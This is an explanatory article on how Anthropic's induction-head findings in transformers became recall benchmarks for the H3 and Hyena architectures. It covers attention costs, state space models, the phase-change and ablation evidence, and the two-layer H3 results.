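# Induction heads as the design target for the H3 and Hyena long-context architectures

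## Attention, its cost, and the alternatives before H3

A language model is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Most large language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Attention requires a lot of computation on long texts, so researchers have looked for replacement layers that require less. H3 (December 2022) and Hyena (February 2023) are two such layers. Their designers chose recall tests that drew on the induction head, a mechanism that researchers at the AI company Anthropic had described in transformers. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that came after it.

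Comparisons between such layers usually turn on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $N$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_N$ it is

$$\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(t_i \mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

A model that always spread its probability evenly over 20 tokens, including the correct one, would have a perplexity of 20. Lower perplexity is better, and two scores are comparable only if both models are evaluated on the same text, tokenized the same way.

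In-context learning is a model's use of earlier text in the prompt to predict later text better, without any change to its weights. For example, if a story gives a character's full name on page one, a model with this ability will assign the surname a higher probability when the first name reappears on page ten. If the character is new, the model cannot have learned the pairing in training and has to get it from the prompt. Any replacement for attention must also be able to use the prompt this way.

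### How attention works and what it costs

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer. Each token enters a layer as a vector. An attention head multiplies that vector by three learned matrices to get a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The head then takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the key of every token up to and including $i$, turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one (the softmax function), and outputs the weighted average of the values:

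$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ stops the scores from growing with $d$. The restriction to $j \le i$, called the causal mask, keeps the model from using the tokens it has to predict.

The weights depend on what the tokens contain. If one key matches the query much better than the rest, its value gets nearly all the weight and the output is close to a copy of that value, whether the token is three positions back or three thousand.

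Attention compares every pair of tokens. A head computes about half a million scores for 1,000 tokens and about fifty million for 10,000, so the work per layer grows as $N^2 d$. Vaswani and colleagues compared this with a recurrent layer, which reads tokens one at a time and needs work of order $N d^2$. For the sentences they were translating, $N$ was usually smaller than $d$, so attention needed less computation. It could also process all positions at once during training. The quadratic growth became a problem only when people wanted models to read long documents.

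A transformer that generates text one token at a time keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a key-value cache and adds a new pair at every step (*BeaconKV*, 2026). *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) states that the computation for each generated token grows with the square of the current length, but that holds only for a model that recomputes everything at every step. With a cache, the model compares the new query with each stored key once, so the computation per token and the memory both grow in proportion to the length.

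The memory can be large. By the formula in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the cache takes up

$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times \text{bytes per number},$$

where the 2 stands for keys plus values. Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, needs 327,680 bytes per token at two bytes per number. One text of 128,000 tokens comes to 42 GB, more than half the memory of an 80 GB accelerator, and a million tokens would take 328 GB. Llama-3-70B already shares its key-value heads among several query heads to save space. Sharing of this kind lowers the cost per token but leaves the growth linear.

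### Linear attention

One way out is to change the similarity function. Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced the exponential of the dot product with $\phi(q) \cdot \phi(k)$, where $\phi$ is a fixed function that turns a vector into another vector with positive entries. The query then factors out of the sum over earlier tokens, and the layer can keep that sum as it goes:

$$S_i = S_{i-1} + \phi(k_i)\, v_i^\top, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + \phi(k_i), \qquad o_i^\top = \frac{\phi(q_i)^\top S_i}{\phi(q_i)^\top z_i}.$$

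Each token adds the product of its key and its value to the matrix $S$, and a query reads from the total. The vector $z$ only normalises the result. The size of $S$ depends on the key and value dimensions, not on the number of tokens, so memory stays constant during generation and total work grows linearly with length. "Transformers are RNNs" reported generation up to 4,000 times faster than with standard transformers on very long sequences.

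Linear attention is a different operation from softmax attention, because matching the exponential exactly would need a $\phi$ with infinitely many dimensions. Softmax attention keeps every key-value pair separately, while linear attention adds all the pairs into one matrix. If two keys have overlapping feature vectors, a query for one also retrieves some of the other's value.

### State space models

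State space models (SSMs) came from control theory, and they too carry a summary of fixed size. In the notation of Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, the paper that introduced H3, an SSM turns a sequence of numbers $u_1, u_2, \dots$ into outputs $y_1, y_2, \dots$ by way of a state $x_i$, a vector of $m$ numbers:

$$x_i = A x_{i-1} + B u_i, \qquad y_i = C x_i + D u_i.$$

The matrix $A$ determines how the old state carries over, $B$ how the new input enters the state, and $C$ how the layer reads the state out. $D$ passes the current input directly to the output. The model learns all four during training. Since $u_i is a single number and a token is a vector, a layer runs many SSMs in parallel, one for each coordinate.

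Computed this way, the model has to finish step $i-1$ before it can start step $i$, which is fine for generation and slow for training on hardware built for parallel work. Gu, Goel and Ré (2021), in *Efficiently Modeling Long Sequences with Structured State Spaces*, got around this by unrolling the recurrence. With a starting state of zero and $D$ left out, three tokens give

$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= CB\,u_1,\\ y_2 &= CAB\,u_1 + CB\,u_2,\\ y_3 &= CA^2B\,u_1 + CAB\,u_2 + CB\,u_3. \end{aligned}$$

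Each row has the same coefficients as the row above, shifted by one place. These coefficients form a filter $f = (CB, CAB, CA^2B, \dots)$, and the output is the convolution of the input with $f$.

For a one-number state with $A = 0.5$, $B = C = 1$, and inputs 4, 6 and 8, the recurrence gives $x_1 = 4$, $x_2 = 0.5 \times 4 + 6 = 8$, and $x_3 = 0.5 \times 8 + 8 = 12$. The filter is $(1, 0.5, 0.25)$, and the convolution gives the third output directly: $0.25 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 6 + 1 \times 8 = 12$.

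Computed directly, a convolution with a filter as long as the text still takes about $N^2$ multiplications. Mehta, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Long Range Language Modeling via Gated State Spaces*, use polynomials to explain a faster method. If the filter is written as $1 + 0.5z + 0.25z^2$ and the input as $4 + 6z + 8z^2$, the coefficient of $z^2$ in their product is $8 + 3 + 1 = 12$, the third output again, and the lower coefficients are the first two outputs. The fast Fourier transform (FFT) multiplies long polynomials in $O(N \log N)$ steps by transforming both sequences, multiplying the results point by point and transforming back. For 8,192 tokens, $N^2$ is about 67 million and $N \log_2 N$ about 106,000, though constant factors reduce the advantage.

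So an SSM can train as a convolution and generate as a recurrence. This is possible because the SSM is time-invariant, meaning that $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ are the same at every position, whatever the input. The weight of an earlier token therefore depends only on how far back it is. In the example, the token one step back always has a weight of 0.5, whether it is a comma or a name that will matter later in the text. Attention computes its weights from the tokens themselves, which a single time-invariant layer cannot do. A deep stack can do somewhat more because it has nonlinear steps between layers.

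### S4 and S4D

An SSM with an arbitrary $A$ performs poorly. Gu, Goel and Ré traced this to the repeated multiplication by $A$, which tends to make signals from long ago vanish or explode. They instead initialized $A$ to the HiPPO matrix, which makes the state compress the whole input history using orthogonal polynomials. In earlier work, replacing a random matrix with this one had raised accuracy from 60% to 98% on a task where the model reads handwritten digits pixel by pixel.

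The filter needs high powers of $A$, which take a lot of computation when $A$ is the HiPPO matrix. S4, the model that Gu, Goel and Ré built, splits the matrix into an easily diagonalised part and a low-rank correction. It computes the filter in time roughly proportional to $m + N$, but the algorithm is intricate. Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2022) showed in *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* that most of it could be removed. Their S4D drops the low-rank correction, following an observation by Gupta, and keeps $A$ diagonal. Each coordinate of the state then evolves independently, so the filter becomes a weighted sum of powers, $f_\ell = \sum_n C_n A_n^\ell B_n$ (with $\ell$ counted from zero), which can be computed in two lines of code.

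These models outperformed transformers on the Long Range Arena, a set of six classification tasks with sequences of 1,000 to 16,000 steps. S4 averaged 80.5% in its first version and 86.1% after changes to its training settings, while a standard transformer averaged 53.7% and none of the more efficient transformer variants reached 60%. In the hardest task, Path-X, a model reads an image as a string of 16,384 pixels and decides whether a path joins two markers. Earlier models had done no better than guessing on it, but S4 reached 88% and later 96%. S4D averaged 85% across the benchmark. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (Smith, Warrington and Linderman, 2022) introduced a further simplification, S5, which averaged 87.4% and scored 98.5% on Path-X.

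S4 also generated text about 60 times faster than a transformer of similar size, at 48,000 tokens per second against 800. Somvanshi, Islam and colleagues (2025) point out in *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* that these figures measure throughput when generating as many texts at once as fit in memory, not the waiting time for a single request.

### Gated State Spaces and the gap in language

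Gating means multiplying two signals element by element, so that one controls how much of the other passes. A gate value near zero suppresses the signal at that coordinate, while a value near one leaves it nearly unchanged. The layer computes the gate from its input, so the effect varies from token to token.

Mehta and colleagues built this into their Gated State Space layer (GSS). It makes two projections of the input, runs a simplified diagonal SSM over the first, and multiplies the result by the second. They did this mainly for speed, since FFTs were the bottleneck on the Google chips they used. Gating let them run the SSM on vectors a quarter of the usual size without losing accuracy. GSS trained two to three times faster than the diagonal SSM they started from. The SSM inside it was still time-invariant, and the gate acted only on its output.

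They also found that random starting values for $A$ worked as well as the HiPPO-based ones, contrary to what the S4 and S4D papers reported. They noted that they had trained their own models on different data and with far more computation. HiPPO may matter less for language.

How far these models trailed transformers on text depends on which comparison one takes.

| Source | Text | Transformer perplexity | SSM perplexity |
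|---|---|---|---|
| Gu, Goel and Ré | WikiText-103 (Wikipedia articles) | 20.51 | S4: 20.95 |
| Mehta and colleagues | LM1B (single sentences) | 13.51 | GSS: 13.26 |
| Mehta and colleagues | PG-19 (books) | 11.24 to 11.55 | GSS: 12.84 |
| Fu and colleagues | OpenWebText (web pages) | 20.6 | GSS: 24.0; S4D: 24.9 |

Within each row, the models have about the same number of parameters. GSS did best on LM1B, but that test uses isolated sentences, which provide little earlier text to draw on. The PG-19 baselines are block-recurrent transformers, which pass a state from one segment of a book to the next and so have some access to text unavailable to GSS. When Mehta and colleagues doubled the depth of GSS, so that it took as long to train as the baselines, it reached 11.33, closing the gap. Adding a few attention layers, each restricted to chunks of 512 tokens, lowered the score to 10.52.

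The OpenWebText row shows the largest gap and is the most controlled comparison of the four. Every model had 12 layers and about 125 million parameters, and was trained on 50 billion tokens with the same settings. GSS had a perplexity of 24.0 against the transformer's 20.6, so the probability it gave the correct next token was about 14% lower, as a geometric average. Fu and colleagues wrote that SSMs often trailed transformers by multiple points. That fits their own measurements better than it fits S4's result on WikiText-103, where the gap was 0.8 points at first and 0.4 after retraining.

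They named three possible causes. Attention might have abilities that SSMs lacked, transformers might have benefited from years of tuning by large organisations, or the hardware might favour attention. The hardware does favour attention in speed. An Nvidia A100 can do up to 312 trillion operations per second on its matrix-multiplication units but only 20 to 40 trillion without them, and standard FFT software could not use those units. This explains why SSMs ran slower than their operation counts suggested and why few people had trained large ones, but it cannot explain a worse perplexity after the same number of tokens.

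Tuning is harder to rule out. Retraining with a longer context and a smaller batch had lowered S4's perplexity on WikiText-103 from 21.28 to 20.95 with essentially the same architecture, and giving every model the same settings is unfair if those settings suit transformers best. Still, that gain of a third of a point is small compared with a gap of three or four points. The remaining explanation was expressivity, meaning whether an SSM layer could carry out the necessary operations at all. Perplexity on web text is a poor measure of expressivity because many other things affect it too. Fu and colleagues instead used very small artificial languages taken from Anthropic's work on induction heads.

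## The induction head as Anthropic described it

The artificial languages grew out of two Anthropic papers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied the weights of some very small transformers to work out what they compute, and found induction heads. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that these heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Both groups gave safety as their motive, reasoning that researchers who can reverse-engineer a language model may be able to explain its present safety problems and anticipate those of more powerful models. Olsson and colleagues were also concerned about abilities that appear abruptly during training, because dangerous behaviour could appear the same way.

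### The two-head circuit

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one or two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). In a standard transformer, MLPs transform each token's vector separately and make up about two thirds of the parameters. Leaving them out was a drastic simplification, but it let the researchers write the whole model as a sum of terms and examine the terms one by one.

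In such a model, every token has a vector, called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Each head reads from this vector and adds its output to it, so a head in a later layer can use what an earlier head wrote. Each head works with far fewer dimensions than the vector has, so the vector can hold several pieces of information at once. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

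A head's queries and keys determine where it attends, while its values and an output matrix that maps them back into the residual stream determine what it writes. An induction head relies on this separation to select a token by what came before it and then copy the token itself.

Suppose a text reads Q F T M Q, where each letter is a token and the order is random, so nothing learned in training helps to predict what comes next. A head in the first layer, the previous-token head, gives nearly all its weight to the previous position and copies the token there into the current vector. The vector at F then holds F and, in other dimensions, a record that Q came before it. Likewise, the vector at T gets a record of F, the vector at M gets a record of T, and the vector at the final Q gets a record of M.

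The induction head, in the second layer, computes its keys from these records and its queries from the tokens themselves. The query at the final Q therefore matches the key at F and no other. With invented scores of 5 for a match and 0 for a mismatch, the computation looks like this:

| Position | Token | Key (the token before) | Score against the query Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q | none | 0 | 0.7% |
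| 2 | F | Q | 5 | 97.4% |
| 3 | T | F | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | M | T | 0 | 0.7% |
| 5 | Q | M | 0 | 0.7% |

The head's output is then close to a copy of F, which raises the logit for F. If the next token is F, the same steps lead to T and then M, so the circuit can reproduce a whole passage from one matching token. If the current token has not occurred before, the induction heads in these models attend to a special token at the start of the text and contribute almost nothing.

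The trained heads did not match this description exactly. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed in detail, the previous-token head also gave some weight to the current token and to the one two places back. They tested their account on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also examined the weights. A matrix that matches or copies tokens should generally connect each token with itself, and such matrices tend to have positive eigenvalues. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. They warned that positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but do not prove it.

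Other circuits can perform the same operation. In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a head that finds the previous copy of the current token and records its position. The induction head then uses that position to attend to the token after that copy. A replacement for attention would have to reproduce the operation, but not necessarily the two heads.

### Why one attention layer falls short

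In a one-layer model, the score between two tokens depends only on the tokens and their positions. The final Q in the example would give F the same score whether F followed Q or M. Attending to the first Q instead would not help, because the causal mask keeps information about the later F out of the vector there. The model needs an earlier step that attaches the first Q to F before the head scores F.

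One-layer models can still copy, but more crudely. Elhage and colleagues showed that they amount to a table of two-token statistics plus a set of "skip-trigrams", rules of the form "if A occurred somewhere earlier and the current token is B, make C more likely". For example, an earlier "keep" and a current "in" make "mind" more likely. A single head that has learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" also has to raise the probability of "keep … in bay", because where a head attends and what it writes are determined separately. In the one-layer model they examined, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied tokens, but only to places where the training statistics made those tokens plausible.

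An induction head does not depend on such statistics, so it can supply even an invented character's surname after a single earlier appearance.

### Prefix matching and copying

Tracing a circuit through the weights becomes much harder once a model has MLPs and many layers. For larger models, Olsson and colleagues therefore defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counts as an induction head if it does two things:

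- **Prefix matching:** it attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, or of the last few tokens.
- **Copying:** its output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

To measure prefix matching, Anthropic generated 25 random tokens, repeated them four times, and computed the average share of attention that a head gave to the positions where the pattern would continue. Random tokens matter because, in ordinary text, a head could score well by attending to words that usually follow the current one. The copying score runs from −1 to 1 and compares how much the head raises the attended token's logit with how much it raises the others. Heads fall along a continuum, though some score far above chance. In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with direct measurements from the weights.

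The definition covers only literal repetition. Olsson and colleagues suspected that in large models the same heads also match the current token to an earlier one that is similar but not identical, and that the model then predicts something similar to what followed it. Such a head could help translate a sentence by matching an English word with its French equivalent. They hypothesized that induction heads, in this broad sense, "might constitute the mechanism for the actual majority of all in-context learning" in large transformers, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

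### Measuring in-context learning

Researchers use the term in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot learning, in which a prompt shows a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. The other is the broad sense, better prediction of later text from earlier text, which Olsson and colleagues chose because it does not depend on a selection of tasks. They measured it with the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct token:

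$$\text{in-context learning} = \text{loss at token 50} - \text{loss at token 500},$$

averaged over many texts. (They subtracted in the other order, so their scores are negative.) Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a difference of 0.4 means that perplexity at token 500 is about a third lower than at token 50. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but found that other choices led to similar conclusions.

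After the early part of training, the score was about 0.4 for nearly every model with more than one layer, from a tiny two-layer model to one with 13 billion parameters. Olsson and colleagues found this strange. Large models predict late tokens better than small ones, but they gain most of that lead within the first ten tokens, and after that both improve by about the same amount. The score therefore does not capture much of what large models do better with a prompt.

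### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, typically between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, or between 1 and 3 billion in the small models. Induction heads formed during the same interval, and the otherwise smooth training loss curve showed a visible bump. The researchers called this a phase change. One-layer models had no phase change, formed no induction heads and never got much better at using context.

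The predictions changed as one would expect if induction heads were responsible. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Small models trained only on books went through the same change. Olsson and colleagues saw no sign that a scheduled adjustment to the training settings had caused it, but this is less certain for the small models because their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, within the interval when the change happened.

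The timing is still only correlational evidence. As Olsson and colleagues pointed out, models might gain a general ability to combine layers at this point, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that contribute to in-context learning. The largest models had only about 15 saved snapshots each, so two changes could seem to coincide when they did not. The mechanism could also change after the phase change even though the score stays constant. Predictions at token 50 keep improving, so the model may need new abilities to maintain the same lead at token 500.

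### Changing the architecture and removing heads

To go beyond correlation, Olsson and colleagues made induction easier to learn. They let each head mix a token's key with the key of the token before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is a number that the model learns for each head, and $\sigma$ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. With these "smeared keys", F's key can contain Q without help from an earlier layer. If induction heads cause the jump in in-context learning, one-layer models should now have it too, and they did. Two-layer models had it earlier than before. The result suggests that one-layer transformers normally lack the jump because they can't access the preceding token at the moment of comparison, and that a very simple mechanism can provide this access. Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction is the minimal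 mechanism for a large improvement, but allowed that bigger models might use others as well.

The strongest evidence came from ablation, which means removing a head from a trained model and measuring what gets worse. Anthropic's researchers set the output of one head at a time to zero and held the attention patterns of all later heads fixed, so that the removal could not change where those heads attended. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training.

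Small models with MLPs gave similar results, but these are harder to interpret. A head may matter only because an MLP uses its output, and if two heads do the same job, removing one may have little effect. The measure can also mislead, because removing most of the other heads in the attention-only models increased measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues explained that damaging ordinary prediction leaves more room for context to help, which widens the gap between tokens 50 and 500.

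In a comment published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described a test on two-layer attention-only models. His group replaced the heads' attention patterns with idealised ones, rather than removing the heads. An exact previous-token pattern preserved 99% of the previous-token head's contribution to the loss. For the induction head, a pattern that attended only to exact matches of one token preserved about 65%, and adding matches of two tokens raised this to about 75%. Even in these small models, about a quarter of the induction head's contribution did not come from simple token matching.

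### What the evidence shows for large models

Olsson and colleagues did not run ablations on their full-scale models, which ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. A full set would have taken a lot of compute, because a larger model has more heads to remove and each test takes longer. For these models they relied on the phase change, the similarity between small and large models, and individual heads that did more than copy.

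Anthropic's researchers described three such heads in the 13-billion-parameter model. One copied repeated text literally. Another attended to the corresponding word when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. It had a prefix-matching score of 0.85 but a copying score of only 0.20, and the researchers guessed that later layers had to process its output. The third handled a classification puzzle with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", in which the digit depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. At the colon, where the model must predict the digit, about 65% of this head's attention went to earlier lines of the right category, even when other lines shared a word with the current one. All three heads also met the definition of an induction head on random tokens. These examples make the broad hypothesis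 plausible, but they do not show how much of a large model's in-context learning comes from such heads.

The paper includes a summary of how strong its authors considered the evidence:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

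The "medium" rating for the last entry seems generous. Larger models have more heads that could combine in other ways, and Olsson and colleagues named these heads as the most compelling alternative explanation. If they also form during the phase change, the training curves would look the same whichever heads produced most of the in-context learning.

### Function-vector heads

Other researchers later ran ablations on larger models, using few-shot tasks. Crosbie and Shutova found that removing a small fraction of the strongest induction heads reduced the benefit of examples by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, according to Sabry and Belz's *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025). This result appeared to extend the causal evidence beyond small models.

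Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, argued that such results had confused two kinds of head. They pointed instead to function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. If a prompt gives ten words with their capitalised forms and then a new word, a model cannot copy the answer from the prompt, but it could infer the task from the examples and apply it. To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers in the examples so that the examples no longer showed the task, then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. A head got a high function-vector score if this made the correct answer more likely.

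They compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads on each score were mostly different, with no overlap in seven models. The scores were still related, because function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the strongest induction heads could therefore remove some of the function-vector mechanism too.

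In Yin and Steinhardt's first test, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy across 19 tasks, and removing function-vector heads lowered it more. They then repeated the test but kept any head that also ranked in the top 2% on the other score. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads now did about as little damage as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy considerably. In the smallest model, removing either kind had similar effects.

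The result changed when they used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between tokens 50 and 500. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the gap shrank as models grew. So the two groups disagree less than it seems. Induction heads help a model predict later tokens in ordinary text, which is a different ability from learning a task from examples.

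One could reasonably object that leaving the overlapping heads in place decides in advance whether their effect is attributed to induction or to function vectors. A head that does both might need its induction behaviour to produce function vectors. But function-vector heads with low induction scores also turned out to be important, which is hard to explain if the ability depends on induction in the finished model.

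Induction may still matter earlier in training. In the Pythia models, a family with public training checkpoints, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise when the induction heads appeared and kept improving afterwards. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores early on and lost them later. Yin and Steinhardt saw no head change in the other direction, and they speculated that learning induction helps models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. But some function-vector heads never had high induction scores, so induction cannot be the only route. Removing induction heads during training would directly test whether function-vector heads can form without them.

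Sabry and Belz tried the reverse, encouraging induction. They trained models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, and in some runs mixed in short strings of 20 random tokens followed by an exact copy. These strings were frequent at first and were phased out over training, and all runs of a given size used the same amount of compute. The strings reliably increased induction-head activity, but few-shot performance did not consistently improve. On standard benchmarks, the best of the 1-billion-parameter models with added strings averaged 24.3, against 24.2 for training on natural text alone. On simple tasks such as capitalising words, natural text alone did best at that size. Differences are hard to detect when standard benchmark scores are this low, so this is weak evidence that more induction never helps.

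Removing the top induction heads still hurt these models more than removing random ones, and the relative loss was greatest in the models trained only on natural text. This fits Crosbie and Shutova's result, but a comparison with random heads has the weakness Yin and Steinhardt identified. Sabry and Belz's main conclusion, that a model can show more induction behaviour without depending on it more, holds whether or not that comparison is sound.

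### Induction as a target for other architectures

When Fu and colleagues chose their artificial languages in 2022, the available evidence gave them good reason to think a replacement for attention should be able to perform induction. Olsson and colleagues had offered induction heads as a major explanation for why transformers use context better than LSTMs, older recurrent networks that also carry a fixed-size state. They expected this to hold for natural text, but noted that LSTMs had beaten transformers on one synthetic dataset.

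The later work gives little reason to doubt the choice of induction heads as a design target for improving perplexity. Induction heads help loss fall over the course of a text, and the gap between SSMs and transformers on web text was measured in perplexity. But the later work weakens the idea that induction is the source of in-context learning as a whole. In larger transformers, learning a task from examples seems to depend mainly on other heads, even if some of them begin as induction heads.

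All of these experiments are also limited to showing what a transformer relies on, and a model without attention might learn from its prompt by other means. A layer that cannot do induction will probably do worse on names and phrases that recur in a text, but the ability to do induction may not make a layer good at few-shot tasks, so its designers would have to test those separately.

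## From a circuit to a test

In papers on attention and its replacements, "induction head" can mean a circuit, a behaviour or a task. The circuit is the pair of heads that Anthropic's researchers found in transformers. The behaviour is continuing a repeated pattern, by whatever mechanism. The task is an artificial dataset that researchers use to train a model and measure how often it continues the pattern correctly.

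A model can continue repeated patterns without the usual induction circuit. GPT-2 does it with a different pair of heads, and a one-layer transformer with smeared keys does it without a previous-token head. Part of the circuit can also exist without the behaviour. In models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that attended to the token an induction head would choose but had negative copying scores, so they mostly raised the logits of other tokens. A layer with no attention heads can still pass the task. Fu and colleagues needed a behavioural test because they wanted to compare attention with layers that have no heads to inspect.

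### The two tasks in the H3 paper

Fu and colleagues built one task around a special marker, written ⊢. Each sequence has 30 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. The marker occurs once within the sequence and again at the end, and the model has to output the token that followed it the first time. In a shortened example, the answer to "d a ⊢ f c b ⊢" is f. They called this task "Induction Head", but calling it the "induction task" avoids confusion with the circuit.

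The other task is associative recall, with sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 10. Keys and values alternate, the last token repeats one of the keys, and the model has to give that key's value. For "b 4 d 1 a 3 b" the answer is 4. A proof in the paper's appendix uses a formal version with four keys and four values. Each sequence assigns every key one fixed value, and the keys appear in random order and can recur. The paper gives 25% as the chance level for the scored task, which fits a choice among four values.

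Despite its name, the induction task tests less of what an induction head does than associative recall does. The cue in the induction task is always the marker ⊢, so a model can learn the fixed rule of keeping whatever comes after ⊢, without ever checking whether two tokens are the same. In associative recall, the cue changes from one sequence to the next. Associative recall is still easier than the repeated random sequences that Olsson and colleagues used, where any token can be the cue, because it has few possible keys and the model can always tell a key from a value.

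The training also differed. Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in models trained on ordinary text, whereas Fu and colleagues trained each model on the task itself. In a comment published with the induction heads paper, Tom Lieberum reported that models easily learned induction on a synthetic dataset with contexts of only four tokens. He suspected that the context length a model needs to learn induction depends mainly on how useful induction is for the data. In Fu and colleagues' tasks, only recall reliably gives the right answer. A layer that passes can learn recall under those conditions, but it might not learn it from web pages, where recall helps with only some of the tokens.

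Fu and colleagues adapted Olsson and colleagues' construction to sketch a two-layer attention model that solves associative recall. The induction circuit is enough to solve this task because each value directly follows its key. However, a perfect score does not prove that a trained attention model uses the circuit.

### Where associative recall came from

Researchers used associative recall as a test years before anyone described an induction head. Fu and colleagues cited *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, by Ba, Hinton and colleagues (2016), in which each string is a series of letters, each followed by a digit. After a separator, one of the letters appears again and the network must answer with its digit. For the string j0a5s5z2??a, the answer is 5. Each letter appears only once before the separator, so the network has only one chance to store each pair.

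Ba and colleagues were testing a recurrent network with an additional memory, a matrix that changes as the network reads:

$$F_t = \lambda F_{t-1} + \eta\, h_t h_t^\top.$$

Here $h_t$ is the network's hidden state, $\eta$ sets how strongly a new state enters the matrix, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly older states fade. Multiplying $F$ by a later state gives a sum of earlier states, each weighted by its age and by its dot product with the later one. The matrix $S$ in linear attention works similarly, but has separate keys and values and no decay. Ba and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked a toy task that suited their method.

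With 20 recurrent units, their network got 1.8% of the test strings wrong, while an LSTM got 60.8% wrong. The LSTM's error fell to 1.9% with 50 units and to zero with 100, so it could recall but needed more units. A low score at a single size can therefore mean that a model's state is too small, even if the model could perform the operation with a larger state.

Ba and colleagues traced the still older idea of associative memory to work from 1969 to 1982 on networks that reconstruct a stored pattern from weights shared by many patterns. They noted that such a memory with $N^2$ weights cannot be expected to hold more than $N$ vectors of $N$ real numbers, and that Hopfield's networks, using a simple storage rule, can store only about $0.15N$ binary vectors.

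An earlier test called associative recall used a different question. *Neural Turing Machines* (2014) introduced a neural network that reads from and writes to an external memory. In the test, the network is given a list of items, then one of them again, and has to output the item that followed it in the list. *Implementing Neural Turing Machines* (2018) used the same task with two to six items, each consisting of three six-bit vectors. This version does not divide items into keys and values, so it is closer to an induction head's behaviour than either task in the H3 paper.

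The network found the place in memory where it had stored the cue, then moved forward by one place. GPT-2's version of the induction circuit follows the same steps. A very different architecture had learned the behaviour about seven years before Anthropic described the circuit.

Researchers still use the name for both tasks. *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), for instance, tests associative recall in the next-item form.

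| Test | Cue | Correct continuation | What the model trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Neural Turing Machines*, associative recall | Any item but the last | The next item | The task |
| Ba and colleagues, associative recall | One of the letters | Its digit | The task |
| Olsson and colleagues, repeated random tokens | Any token | The token that followed it before | Ordinary text |
| Fu and colleagues, induction task | A fixed marker | The token that followed it before | The task |
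| Fu and colleagues, associative recall | One of a few keys | Its value | The task |

### How the two-layer models scored

To compare the layers, Fu and colleagues took a small two-layer model in the style of GPT and replaced its attention with each alternative in turn. Every token had a vector of 32 numbers, and the MLPs had 128 hidden units. Each model trained for 200 passes over 5,000 sequences and then had to answer 500 new ones. The scores are percentages of correct answers:

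| Layer | Induction task | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| GSS | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| Guessing at random | 5.0 | 25.0 |

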